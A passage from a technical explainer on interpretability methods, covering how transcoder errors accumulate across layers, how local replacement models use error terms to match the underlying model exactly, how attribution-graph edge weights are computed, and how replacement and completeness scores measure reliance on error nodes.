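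The same trade-off arises in *Network of Theseus (like the ship)* (2025), which replaces a network piece by piece and compares several orders for training the replacement layers. Training each layer independently on the original network's activations prevents errors from building up during training, but the layers receive shifted inputs once they run together. Training one layer at a time and then freezing it lets early errors carry forward. By default, the method keeps training all the layers replaced so far whenever it adds a new one, which limits the accumulation. This makes sense when the goal is a network that works well, but it is a problem for interpretability because a layer that corrects its predecessors' mistakes is no longer a copy of the layer it replaced.

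The weight-splitting method of Bushnaq and colleagues avoids much of this problem. During training, they switched off many different combinations of weight components that the method had classified as unimportant, including combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible. Under one setting, the resulting model raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in all three arrangements. The best transcoders did better under their own training conditions but far worse under the others. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the stability partly to their method's use of the original architecture and nonlinearities, which means the model runs part of the original computation.

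### How much 17 layers can add

The 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues studied has no MLP in its first layer, so their CLT replaces 17 MLPs. Suppose that every fresh error has the same length $d$. The total then depends on whether the errors point in the same direction and on how much each later layer stretches or shrinks them:

| Change in length per layer | Errors at right angles | Errors aligned |
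|---|---|---|
| Shrinks by 10 percent | 2.3d | 8.3d |
| Stays the same | 4.1d | 17d |
| Grows by 10 percent | 10.8d | about 40d |

These are illustrations, not measurements. Errors at right angles add up like the sides of a right triangle, which gives $\sqrt{17}\,d \approx 4.1d$ without amplification. Aligned errors simply add up to $17d$. If they also grow by a factor of 1.1 per layer, the total is

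$$d\,(1 + 1.1 + 1.1^2 + \dots + 1.1^{16}) \approx 40d$$

In this last case, the first layer's error grows to 4.6 times its original length by the end, while the last layer's error is unchanged. Amplification therefore makes early errors add more to the total than late ones. If each layer instead shrinks the deviation by 10 percent, the total stays below $10d$ however many layers there are.

Growth of 10 percent per layer does not require an unusual layer. *Chaos in reason* (2026) gives the change in a small perturbation's squared length as it passes through one component with a residual connection:

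$$\|(I+J)e\|^2 = \|e\|^2 + \|Je\|^2 + 2\,e^{\top}Je$$

The term $\|Je\|^2$ is never negative, so the deviation grows unless the component's response points sufficiently against it. A response at right angles to the deviation and slightly less than half as long lengthens it by 10 percent. Normalization limits the size of the input each component receives, but the residual stream still carries the whole deviation forward.

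The four-layer tests by Bushnaq and colleagues give a rough idea of how transcoder errors are aligned. Inserting all four transcoders raised the loss four to five times as much as inserting one. For small deviations, the loss rises roughly with the square of the deviation's length. Four equal errors at right angles would double the length and so raise the loss four times as much as one error, while four aligned errors would raise it sixteen times as much. The measured ratio is much closer to the right-angle case. This ratio is weak evidence about amplification, because an error from a single replaced layer also passes through all the later layers. The square rule may also fail for deviations this large.

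### What trained networks do to a deviation

Quantization lets researchers observe how errors accumulate in larger language models. It stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, so it also introduces a new error in every layer. In *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared the internal activations of quantized and full-precision models at each depth. They found that later layers can shrink, preserve or amplify errors from earlier layers, and that larger models amplify them less.

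At 3 bits per weight, the smallest Qwen3 model in the study, with 0.6 billion parameters, kept 31 percent of its above-chance benchmark performance, while the 14-billion-parameter model kept 88 percent. At 2 bits, no Qwen3 model kept more than 9 percent. Larger models also had smaller fresh errors, so weaker amplification explains only part of the difference at 3 bits. Rounding weights produces different errors from replacing MLPs with transcoders, so it is uncertain whether larger models would also tolerate transcoders better.

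The direction of an error also affects how much of it reaches the output. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed exact Jacobians for every layer of three language models and multiplied them to follow small perturbations through the network. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, but perturbations entering at the first layer reached the end in effectively about seven directions, compared with about 436 for perturbations entering at the last layer. In OLMo 3 7B, the figure for the full network was about 326 before training and about 42 after, so most of the narrowing comes from training.

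A large early error may therefore have little effect if it lies mostly in directions that later layers suppress. But errors that start at right angles to each other may end up aligned, because so few directions remain. The total of $4.1d$ in the table could therefore be too low for a deep model. However, Fernando and Guitchounts measured very small perturbations in the original models, and reconstruction errors may be too large for the same description to hold.

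Even rounding errors can grow noticeably. *DifFRACT* builds a local replacement model for an image generator, with error terms that cancel the reconstruction errors and leave little more than floating-point rounding. On an example prompt, the average difference from the original model still increased at each of the 16 blocks (this model's layers) that contained transcoders. The image generator runs the same network four times, removing some noise from the image at each step. When the local model replaced the original only in the first step, the final result had a cosine similarity of 0.985 with the original model's result, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. When it replaced the original only in the last step, the similarity was 1.0000. The later steps had therefore amplified initially tiny differences.

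### Whether dictionary errors are worse than random ones

An experiment in early 2024 suggested that a dictionary's errors affect a model more than random noise of the same size would, so their size alone may not be enough to estimate their effect. When researchers replaced an activation in GPT-2 Small with its SAE reconstruction, the model's predictions changed much more than when they moved the activation the same distance in a random direction.

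*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) repeated the comparison on about 2 million tokens and confirmed the gap, but showed that it depends heavily on the kind of random noise. The earlier experiment used isotropic noise, which is equally likely to point in any direction. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so most isotropic noise falls in directions where activations hardly vary. As a fairer baseline, the paper used the difference between two random vectors with the same covariance as real activations, or between two real activations from other text. Noise in these directions changed the predictions about as much as SAE errors did at layer 6, though the match varied considerably between layers. Dictionary errors thus change the predictions more than isotropic noise of the same size, but usually not much more than noise that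 resembles real activations.

The same experiments show why a small error in one layer can be a poor predictor of the error in the whole model. As Lee and Heimersheim moved an activation further from its true value, the KL divergence at first stayed almost flat and then rose roughly in a straight line. Several errors could each fall within the flat region but add up to one outside it. The change was sharper for SAEs trained on the model's predictions. Along their error directions, the KL divergence stayed low up to a distance of about 50 and then rose steeply. For comparison, two real activations were about 82 apart on average. Training on predictions seems to push errors into directions that are harmless only up to a certain distance.

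Unlike random noise, dictionary errors are also partly predictable. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of an SAE's error vector and over 90 percent of its length. Larger SAEs mostly do poorly on the same contexts as smaller ones. The residual stream changes gradually, so dictionaries in neighbouring layers read similar vectors. If their errors are similar functions of those vectors, the errors may point in similar directions and add up faster than independent errors would. No one has shown this for transcoders, and the four-layer result above suggests that the alignment is limited.

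Reconstructions can still resemble real activations in other ways. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) moved activations step by step towards different targets and recorded where the model's response changed most steeply. The steepest change came after about 41 steps on average when the target was a real activation or its SAE reconstruction, and after about 52 when the target was a random point. The reconstruction error caused a small, systematic shift in the response.

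All of these studies examined SAEs, and the GPT-2 experiments altered only one layer at a time. The closest evidence for transcoders is Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison with pruned neurons. Relative to their size, the transcoders' errors harmed the predictions more than the pruned neurons' errors did, at least when the neurons had a correction trained partly on predictions.

### Replacing many layers in image models

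The clearest tests of accumulation come from image models. *DifFRACT* examines FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator whose first 19 blocks use separate MLPs for image patches and the text prompt. The paper replaces all 32 MLPs in the first 16 blocks with transcoders, without error terms, while attention and normalization run as usual. The transcoders stay in place for all four denoising steps, so an error can pass through the altered blocks four times. The other 3 blocks of this kind and the 38 blocks after them are unchanged.

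On 512 prompts, the final latents (compressed images that a decoder turns into pixels) of the replacement and original models had a mean cosine similarity of 0.784 and a median of 0.796. In ten example images, the replacement model kept the overall composition, the placement of objects and the style, but textures, small objects and sharp edges differed. For two vectors of equal length, a cosine of 0.784 means that the difference between them is about two-thirds as long as either one. Without a baseline similarity between images from unrelated prompts, it is hard to judge how much of the 0.784 comes from the prompt's content rather than from features that all latents share.

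*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* varies the number of replaced layers, which shows more directly where the damage comes from. It uses a 12-layer version of CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with text descriptions of the possible classes. The researchers trained transcoders on the original model's activations, then replaced a growing block of layers at the end of the network and passed each transcoder's output to the next layer. The table shows classification accuracy in percent on two sets of images when transcoders replaced the MLPs at every token position.

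| Layers replaced | CIFAR-100, per-layer | CIFAR-100, CLT | ImageNet-100, per-layer | ImageNet-100, CLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.65 | 61.65 | 80.42 | 80.42 |
| Last 2 | 61.48 | 61.20 | 80.74 | 80.58 |
| Last 5 | 61.10 | 62.08 | 80.02 | 80.44 |
| Last 9 | 56.16 | 54.84 | 76.54 | 75.36 |
| All 12 | 53.89 | 51.12 | 70.10 | 68.90 |

Replacing only the last five layers made almost no difference, but replacing all twelve reduced performance by 8 to 12 percentage points. The drop appeared when transcoders also replaced earlier layers, whose errors pass through more of the network. The size of the new error each layer introduces does not explain the drop. On CIFAR-100, the CLT reconstructed the first layer almost perfectly and did worst in the eighth to tenth layers, where it explained about 86 percent of the variance. Yet replacing those layers did almost no harm as long as the first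 seven stayed intact.

Part of this pattern comes from how CLIP classifies images. It computes its answer from one position, the class token, and the other positions hold patches of the image. An error on a patch affects the answer only if a later attention layer carries it to the class token. Errors that the last MLP makes on patches can't affect the answer, and patch errors from the layers just before it have few attention layers left to carry them there. Late layers would therefore look easy to replace in this test even if their transcoders were poor.

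Another version of the test replaced the MLPs in all 12 layers, but only at the class token. With a CLT, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 61.74 percent, as good as the original model's. A long chain of transcoders can therefore preserve accuracy. The patch tokens were still exact when the class token first attended to them, and small errors at the class token had little effect on them, so attention kept supplying nearly correct information at every layer. A global replacement model of a language model lacks this protection because transcoders replace the MLPs at every token position.

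### How cross-layer writing shortens the chain

With per-layer transcoders, a signal that the underlying model amplifies in several layers passes through several encoders in turn, so a mistake at one step affects the next. A CLT feature needs to read the signal only once. Leaving out attention again, the deviation becomes

$$e^{\ell+1} = e^{\ell} + \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,(\tilde{a}^{\ell'} - a^{\ell'}) + d^{\ell}$$

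where $a^{\ell'}$ and $\tilde{a}^{\ell'}$ are the feature activations at layer $\ell'$ in the underlying model's run and in the free run. The encoder of the first replaced layer reads an exact input, so its features have the same activations in both runs and pass on no inherited error, even when they write to the last layer. In the two-layer example, a feature that read the original input of 1 could write 0.4 to layer one and 0.9 to layer two. The output would be 2.3, and the gap would be 0.2, the sum of the fresh errors.

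CLTs still make fresh errors, though, and 17 aligned ones would add up to $17d$. The residual stream also still carries the deviation, and attention reads it at every layer. Much of the information in a language model reaches a token position only through attention, so a CLT has to read many features in later layers, where the input has already changed. A mistake in such a feature can also spread further than with per-layer transcoders. If the deviation wrongly activates a feature at the fourth of 17 replaced layers, a CLT can add that feature's decoder vectors to 14 MLP outputs, while a per-layer transcoder would add one vector to one output.

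The measured benefit of cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) varies. Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs outperformed per-layer transcoders on the 18-layer language model, though even the largest CLT reached only 50 percent agreement. In tests by Bushnaq and colleagues, CLTs trained on predictions failed as badly as per-layer transcoders when the researchers switched between true and altered inputs. In CLIP, CLTs did slightly worse than per-layer transcoders when they replaced every MLP at every position, probably because they made little use of writing across layers on image patches. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* finds that, in a related CLIP model, most of each MLP's reconstructed output on patches came from features at the same layer, so the chain from layer to layer remained nearly as long as before.

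## Making the replacement exact on one prompt

A local replacement model keeps errors from building up by correcting every transcoder's output before the next layer reads it.

### The construction

Building the model takes five steps:

1. Run the underlying model once on the prompt.
2. Record the attention patterns, the normalization denominators, and the input and output of every MLP.
3. Run the transcoders on the recorded MLP inputs, which no other transcoder has altered.
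4. Subtract each transcoder estimate from the true MLP output and store the difference as a constant.
5. Assemble a model that uses the transcoders in place of the MLPs, adds the stored differences to their outputs, and uses the recorded patterns and denominators instead of computing new ones.

The stored difference is the error term. At layer $\ell$ and token position $c$, it is

$$\epsilon^{\ell}_c = y^{\ell}_c - \hat{y}^{\ell}_c$$

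where $y$ is the true MLP output and $\hat{y}$ the estimate. Each error term is a vector as wide as the residual stream, and there is one for every layer and position. With a CLT, features from several layers contribute to the same estimate, so the error belongs to the layer that receives the estimate and not to any one of the layers that contributed.

In *DifFRACT*, the rewritten attention layers give slightly different results from the original ones because of floating-point rounding, so the method also stores the differences as constants and adds them back.

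### Why every activation matches

The proof goes through the layers in order. Let $\bar{x}$ be the residual stream of the local replacement model and $x$ that of the underlying model. Both models start from the same embeddings, so $\bar{x} = x$ at the first layer.

Now suppose that the two residual streams are equal at every position up to the input of layer $\ell$. The attention heads then read the same vectors, and they use the recorded patterns and denominators, so they produce the same outputs. The encoders at layer $\ell$ therefore read the same input as in step 3 and give the same feature activations. The features of earlier layers also match, by the same argument, so the transcoders' combined estimate is again $\hat{y}^{\ell}$. Adding the error term gives

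$$\bar{x}^{\ell+1}_{\text{pre}} = x^{\ell}_{\text{mid}} + \hat{y}^{\ell} + (y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}) = x^{\ell}_{\text{mid}} + y^{\ell} = x^{\ell+1}_{\text{pre}}$$

The residual streams are thus equal at the next layer too, and so on up to the logits.

In the error recursion from the previous section, the error term cancels the fresh error $d^{\ell}$ in the layer where it arises, so the deviation stays at zero and later layers have nothing to amplify. A single correction at the end of the network could also produce the right logits, but the features in the intermediate layers would still have the wrong activations.

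### Error terms and freezing do different jobs

The error terms alone are enough for an exact match, so the proof doesn't need frozen attention. If the attention heads recomputed their patterns, they would use the same residual stream and get the same patterns.

Freezing makes the effects of features on one another linear. Without it, a change in one feature could alter an attention pattern or a denominator, and its effect on a later feature would no longer be proportional to the change. The two measures can be combined in four ways:

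| | Attention and normalization recomputed | Attention and normalization frozen |
|---|---|---|
| **No error terms** | No exact match, nonlinear effects (global replacement model) | No exact match, linear effects |
| **Error terms** | Exact match, nonlinear effects | Exact match, linear effects (local replacement model) |

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen use the name "local replacement model" once they have added the error terms, and freeze attention and normalization in a later step. Ameisen and colleagues include both the error terms and the freezing in the definition.

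After freezing, the only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold that each feature applies to its own input. The linear quantity is therefore a feature's preactivation, the value before the threshold. *DifFRACT* gives another reason to work with preactivations. They are informative even for an inactive feature, because a preactivation just below zero means that the feature almost became active, whereas its activation would be zero.

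### The weight of an edge

An attribution graph needs a number for the direct effect of each node on each later one. Take a target feature $t$ with encoder vector $w_t$. Its preactivation $h_t$ is the dot product of $w_t$ with the residual stream at the target's layer and position, plus any bias. In the frozen model, a vector $v$ written to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $c$ can reach the target only through linear operations. Its contribution to the preactivation is therefore

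$$v^{\top} J_{c,\ell \to t}\, w_t$$

where $J$ is the frozen Jacobian, a matrix that combines all the linear routes from the source to the target. Ameisen and colleagues expand it as a sum over paths:

$$J_{c,\ell \to t} = \sum_{p} \pi_p$$

Each path has one step per layer. A step either stays in the residual stream, which changes nothing, or goes through an attention head to the same position or a later one. A step through a head multiplies by the head's fixed matrix and by the recorded attention weight between the two positions. The matrix $\pi_p$ is the product of the steps on path $p$. No path goes through an MLP or a transcoder, so $J$ gives only direct effects.

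Everything in the residual stream comes from the embeddings and the MLP outputs, apart from constants, because attention only moves and transforms what is already there. In the local replacement model, each MLP output is a sum of decoder vectors and an error term. Substituting this sum gives

$$h_t = \underbrace{\sum_{c} \text{Emb}_c^{\top} J_{c,0 \to t}\, w_t}_{\text{tokens}} + \underbrace{\sum_{s} a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\big)^{\top} J_{c_s,\ell \to t}\, w_t}_{\text{features}} + \underbrace{\sum_{c,\;\ell < \ell_t} (\epsilon^{\ell}_c)^{\top} J_{c,\ell \to t}\, w_t}_{\text{error terms}} + b_t$$

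Every term except $b_t$ is the weight of one edge. For a source feature $s$, the edge weight is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\big)^{\top} J_{c_s,\ell \to t}\, w_t$$

In words, it is the source's activation times its decoder vectors, propagated through the frozen network to the target's encoder vector. The inner sum is needed because a CLT feature writes to several layers. With a per-layer transcoder, the sum has only one term.

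The constant $b_t$ collects everything that doesn't depend on a source node, such as the biases of encoders, decoders and attention layers. *DifFRACT* computes it as one number per target and leaves it out of the graph, so its edges add up to $h_t - b_t$. Ameisen and colleagues write their CLT without biases, and their edges add up to the preactivation itself.

The factor that multiplies $a_s$ differs slightly from the virtual weight described earlier, because $J$ contains the attention weights and normalization denominators of one prompt. If a per-layer transcoder feature acts only through the residual stream at its own position, the factor is the dot product of the source's decoder vector and the target's encoder vector, up to normalization. If the source and target are at different positions, every path between them goes through at least one attention head, so the factor changes with the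 prompt.

Edges of this kind appear, for example, when Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for the word "Digital" have edges to features at the final position that promote the letter D in the right place in the acronym. These edges run through attention heads, which copy information from the earlier word to the end of the prompt.

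Software computes the edge weights without listing the paths. It places the target's encoder vector at the target's input and runs one backward pass through the underlying model, holding the MLP outputs, attention patterns and denominators constant. This yields the vector $J w_t$ at each earlier point. The edge weight is the dot product of this vector with the source's output vector, multiplied by the source's activation if the source is a feature. One backward pass therefore gives all the edges into one target. For a logit, the starting vector is the token's column of the final matrix minus the average column, because raising all logits equally wouldn't change the probabilities.

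The compute needed grows with the number of targets. Hanna and Ameisen computed incoming edges for at most 7,500 features per prompt, chosen by their estimated influence. This took from a few seconds for Qwen-3 0.6B to a minute or two for the 14B model. *DifFRACT* allows up to 1,000 backward passes per graph, which take about 40 minutes on one H100. An image has far more positions than a short prompt, so its graph starts out much larger.

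### The toy network with error terms

In the two-layer network from the previous section, the real layers compute $0.5x$ and $x - 0.5$, and the transcoders compute $0.4x$ and $0.6x$. For an input of 1, each transcoder falls short of its layer by 0.1 on the true activations, so both error terms are 0.1. The local replacement model then computes

$$1 + (0.4 + 0.1) = 1.5, \qquad 1.5 + (0.9 + 0.1) = 2.5$$

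which matches the true network at both layers, while the free-running version gave 1.4 and 2.24.

Each transcoder here amounts to one feature with an encoder weight of 1 and a decoder weight of 0.4 or 0.6. The network has no attention, so $J$ is 1 everywhere, and the edges are easy to calculate:

| Source | Edge to feature 1 | Edge to feature 2 | Edge to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
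| Feature 1 | | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Error term, layer one | | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Feature 2 | | | 0.9 |
| Error term, layer two | | | 0.1 |
| **Sum** | **1.0** | **1.5** | **2.5** |

The sums are the preactivations of the two features and the output. The edge from feature 1 to the output includes only feature 1's direct effect, which is 0.4. Feature 1 also contributes 0.4 to feature 2, which multiplies this by 0.6 and so adds an indirect effect of 0.24 to the output.

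The error terms fit only this input. With an input of 0.5, the true output is 1.0. The free-running transcoders give 1.12, but adding the old error terms changes this to 1.38. Reusing error terms from another prompt can therefore be less accurate than using none.

### Why a perfect match is no evidence of quality

Nothing in the proof depends on how good the transcoders are. Suppose that the first transcoder computed $-3x$ and the second $7x$, which have nothing to do with the real layers. The error terms would then be 3.5 and −9.5, and the output would still be exact:

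$$1 + (-3 + 3.5) + (10.5 - 9.5) = 2.5$$

With an empty dictionary, whose estimates are all zero, the error terms are 0.5 and 1.0, and the network again returns 2.5.

The match is automatic because the local replacement model stores one error value for each number it has to reproduce, like a curve fitted with a free parameter for every data point. Qwen-3 8B has 36 layers and a residual stream 4,096 wide, so its local replacement model stores 147,456 error values for each token of the prompt.

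The edges add up correctly even when the dictionary is poor. With the transcoders $-3x$ and $7x$, the second feature's preactivation is still $1 - 3 + 3.5 = 1.5$. But the first feature's contribution of −3 corresponds to nothing in the real network, and an error node has to cancel it. To judge a dictionary from the graph, researchers have to look at how much of the influence comes from error nodes.

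Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and diverges further away. The comparison is somewhat generous, because a first-order Taylor approximation also has the right slope, whereas error terms correct only the value. In the toy network, the second transcoder with its error term gives the right output at 1.5, but its slope is 0.6 instead of the real layer's 1. Only experiments that change the activations can detect this difference.

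The match is still useful because it ensures that the features in a graph have the same activations they would have if the encoders ran on the real network. It also ensures that the graph accounts for the whole MLP contribution to the output, including the part nobody can interpret.

### How circuit-tracer uses the real MLPs

The library circuit-tracer, by Hanna and colleagues, automates these steps for open models. A user passes a `ReplacementModel` object and a prompt to the function `attribute`, which returns the edge weights among tokens, features, error nodes and the most likely next tokens. By default, the function includes the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if those make up 95 percent of the probability. Transcoders are often much larger than the underlying model, so the library keeps the decoders on disk and loads them only when needed. Its documentation now lists per-layer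 transcoders for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters and a CLT for GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI.

Despite its name, a `ReplacementModel` may not replace anything when it simply runs on a prompt. Hanna and colleagues do not state how an ordinary forward pass treats the transcoders and error terms. But in their example code, the variable for the logits from such a run is called `original_logits`. Hanna and Ameisen, who use the library, also describe an intervention as an addition to the real MLP's output. If $z$ holds the original feature activations and $z'$ the altered ones, they add $W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z)$. This is the same as running the transcoder with its error term:

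$$W_{\text{dec}}z' + b_{\text{dec}} + \epsilon = W_{\text{dec}}z' + b_{\text{dec}} + \big(y - W_{\text{dec}}z - b_{\text{dec}}\big) = y + W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z)$$

When no feature changes, the added part is zero and the real MLP output remains. Software can therefore leave the real MLPs in place and get the effect of the error terms without computing them. Both details suggest that circuit-tracer does this, though they don't prove it.

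### Which version a reported score describes

Published scores often leave it open which kind of replacement model they describe, partly because the names vary. What Ameisen and colleagues call simply "the replacement model" is the "full replacement model" in Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, from a company that works on interpretability. When a paper doesn't specify the version, a few properties help to tell them apart:

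| | Global replacement model | Local replacement model |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the underlying model | Partial | Exact apart from rounding |
| Effect of a better dictionary | Agreement usually rises | None |
| Result with an empty dictionary | The underlying model without its MLPs | Still exact |
| What it needs for a new prompt | Only the trained weights | A new run of the underlying model |

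A study of AI agents' memory shows why the distinction matters. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, traced circuits in four Qwen-3 models for three operations: writing facts to memory, managing stored facts and reading them back to answer questions. They used the Qwen-3 transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen also used. To check the transcoders, they compared each "replacement model" with the original on 50 prompts per operation:

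| Model | Top-1 agreement | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 98.7% | 0.0004 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 97.3% | 0.0026 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 97.3% | 0.0015 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 98.7% | 0.0012 |

Each model had 150 prompts across the three operations, so these percentages correspond to two or four disagreements per model. The description of the test doesn't mention error terms. Mao and colleagues define a local replacement model with an error term for each input elsewhere, but they don't connect it to these scores.

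Two observations suggest that the scores include error terms or come from a model whose real MLPs were still running. First, a free-running replacement of the MLPs in the 28-layer 0.6B model or the 40-layer 14B model with a KL divergence near 0.001 would be far more accurate than the free-running language models described earlier. Second, the 0.6B and 14B models scored no worse than the other two, although their transcoders are sparser and sparser transcoders usually have larger errors. Error terms would explain this because they would remove the effect of sparsity on the scores.

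An exact construction should give 100 percent agreement, but rounding could explain the few exceptions. Mao and colleagues ran all their experiments in bfloat16, a number format with only two to three significant digits. At that precision, adding an estimate and its error term may not restore the MLP output exactly, and a tiny shift can reverse the order of two tokens with nearly equal scores. Small differences could also arise if the two models ran on different code. By default, circuit-tracer uses model implementations from another library, TransformerLens.

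The prompts could also be part of the explanation. They end in the middle of a fixed output format, and for the managing operation the next token is one of four commands. A free-running model would probably match the original's predictions more often on such prompts than on the passages Ameisen and colleagues used, from which they had removed all confident predictions. But the writing and reading prompts require open-ended content, so the original's predictions should be harder to match there.

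The available evidence does not settle whether the scores contain error terms, but they most likely do in some form. If so, they can't be used to judge the quality of the transcoders. There also seems to be no published free-running score for the same transcoders to compare them with.

In the 0.6B model, switching off the ten main features for managing memory lowered the probability of the predicted token by 0.259 more than switching off random features did. For writing and reading, the difference was close to zero. Mao and colleagues conclude that small models have detectable circuits for managing memories before they have any for the content of those memories. They cite the 98.7 percent agreement to rule out poor transcoders as the reason for the missing circuits. If the agreement score includes error terms, it can't rule this out, because the computation for writing and reading could be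 in those terms, where switching off features would not affect it. The result for managing memory shows that the transcoders capture something at this size. Mao and colleagues also found the same order in two Gemma 3 models with different transcoders, which supports their conclusion better than the agreement score does.

Researchers could check which kind of score a paper reports by setting all decoder vectors and biases to zero, recomputing any error terms and repeating the comparison. A free-running model would then have lost its MLPs and would do very badly. If the agreement stayed at 97 to 99 percent, the score would not depend on the transcoders.

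## Measuring how much of an explanation rests on error nodes

An attribution graph explains little if most of the influence on its output comes from error nodes, which supply whatever the features miss. Ameisen and colleagues therefore score each graph by how much of that influence comes from tokens and features.

### Where tracing stops

An error node has edges to later features and to the output, but no incoming edges. Ameisen and colleagues write that error nodes "pop out of nowhere". An error node represents part of the MLP output, which the underlying model computed from the residual stream. The local replacement model stores that part as a constant, so the graph doesn't show what caused it. Researchers also can't interpret an error node by looking up the passages that activate it, because it is a dense vector that belongs to a single prompt.

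For example, the 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". One of the features involved is active in discussions of basketball. In the published graph, its strongest input has a weight of 0.201 and comes from a similar feature in an earlier layer, which has inputs of its own. Its listed inputs also include ten error nodes. The largest of these, at the word "of" in layer 12, has a weight of −0.039 and is the second-strongest input that suppresses the feature. The graph doesn't show what that part of the MLP output represents or why it suppresses the feature.

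### The influence matrix

An error node can affect the output directly or by way of several features, so its direct edge to the output may understate its importance. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, write out the calculation for a single output token. Let $A_{v,u}$ be the weight of the edge from node $u$ to node $v$. The calculation first drops the signs and scales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1:

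$$\hat{A}_{v,u} = \frac{|A_{v,u}|}{\sum_{u'} |A_{v,u'}|}$$

The strength of a path is the product of the scaled weights along it. The entries of $\hat{A}$ give the strengths of all one-edge paths, those of $\hat{A}^2$ the combined strengths of all two-edge paths, and so on. The influence matrix adds them up:

$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \hat{A})^{-1} - I$$

The sum is finite because edges only run forward through the network, so no path can be longer than the network's depth. If the graph includes several candidate output tokens, Ameisen and colleagues average the tokens' rows of $B$, weighted by each token's probability.

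For an output $t$, the entry $B_{t,u}$ is the probability that a random walk going backwards from $t$ passes through node $u$. At each node, the walk chooses an incoming edge with probability equal to that edge's scaled weight. The walk ends when it reaches a token or an error node, since neither has inputs.

### The replacement score and the completeness score

The replacement score is the probability that the walk ends at a token:

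$$R = \sum_{e\,\in\,\text{tokens}} B_{t,e}$$

The error nodes account for the remaining probability, $1 - R$. A path counts towards the replacement score only if it leads back to the prompt entirely through features.

The completeness score looks at one node at a time. For each feature and for the output, let $f_v$ be the share of the node's scaled inputs that come from tokens or features. The score is the weighted average

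$$C = \frac{\sum_v w_v f_v}{\sum_v w_v}$$

where $w_v$ is $B_{t,v}$ for a feature and 1 for the output itself. An important node therefore counts more than an unimportant one.

The completeness score gives partial credit to paths that end at error nodes. If a path leads from the output back through three features to an error node, it adds nothing to the replacement score, but the completeness score counts the three of its four steps that led to a feature.

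The two scores are linked by a simple relation. A walk can reach at most one error node, because it ends there. The share of all steps that lead to an error node is therefore the probability of ending at one, divided by the average number of steps $\bar{n}$:

$$1 - C = \frac{1 - R}{\bar{n}}$$

With the same replacement score, a graph with longer paths thus has a higher completeness score.

### Both scores for the toy network

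The edge weights of the toy network from the previous section are enough to compute both scores by hand. Dividing each edge by the sum of its target's inputs gives:

| Source | To feature 1 | To feature 2 | To output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0.667 | 0.40 |
| Feature 1 | | 0.267 | 0.16 |
| Error term, layer one | | 0.067 | 0.04 |
| Feature 2 | | | 0.36 |
| Error term, layer two | | | 0.04 |

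The input reaches the output directly, through feature 1, through feature 2, and through both features in turn:

$$R = 0.40 + 0.16 + 0.36 \times 0.667 + 0.36 \times 0.267 = 0.896$$

The layer-one error term has an influence of $0.04 + 0.36 \times 0.067 = 0.064$, and the layer-two error term has 0.04. Together they account for the missing 0.104.

For the completeness score, the shares of readable input are 1 for feature 1, 0.933 for feature 2 and 0.92 for the output. The weight of feature 1 is $0.16 + 0.36 \times 0.267 = 0.256$, and that of feature 2 is 0.36:

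$$C = \frac{0.256 \times 1 + 0.36 \times 0.933 + 1 \times 0.92}{0.256 + 0.36 + 1} = 0.936$$

The previous section also gave this network two useless dictionaries, which matched its output just as exactly. The scores tell them apart from the good one:

| Transcoders | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| $0.4x$ and $0.6x$ | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| $-3x$ and $7x$ | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Empty dictionary | 0.40 | 0.40 |

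An empty dictionary still has a replacement score above zero, because the input also reaches the output directly through the residual stream. In a language model, tokens can also reach the output through attention heads without passing through any feature. A replacement score of 0.4 therefore doesn't mean that the features account for 40 percent of the output. Subtracting the empty dictionary's score on the same prompt would better measure what the features add.

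### Scores of graphs from language models

Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which ends with "telephone". They compare a CLT and per-layer transcoders for the 18-layer model, each with 10 million features in total:

| Dictionary | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.37 | 0.78 |

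The completeness scores are nearly equal, so a single step backwards leads to an error node about as often in either graph. The replacement scores differ much more because walks in the per-layer graph are longer. By the relation above, a walk takes about 2.0 steps on average in the CLT graph and 2.9 in the per-layer graph, so a walk in the per-layer graph has more chances to end at an error node. Ameisen and colleagues measured a similar difference on a question about capital cities, where the average path length from the tokens to the output was 2.3 with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

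They also scored graphs for 260 short passages from the Pile and plotted the averages. Switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores most. Adding features also helped a great deal, but each increase helped less than the one before.

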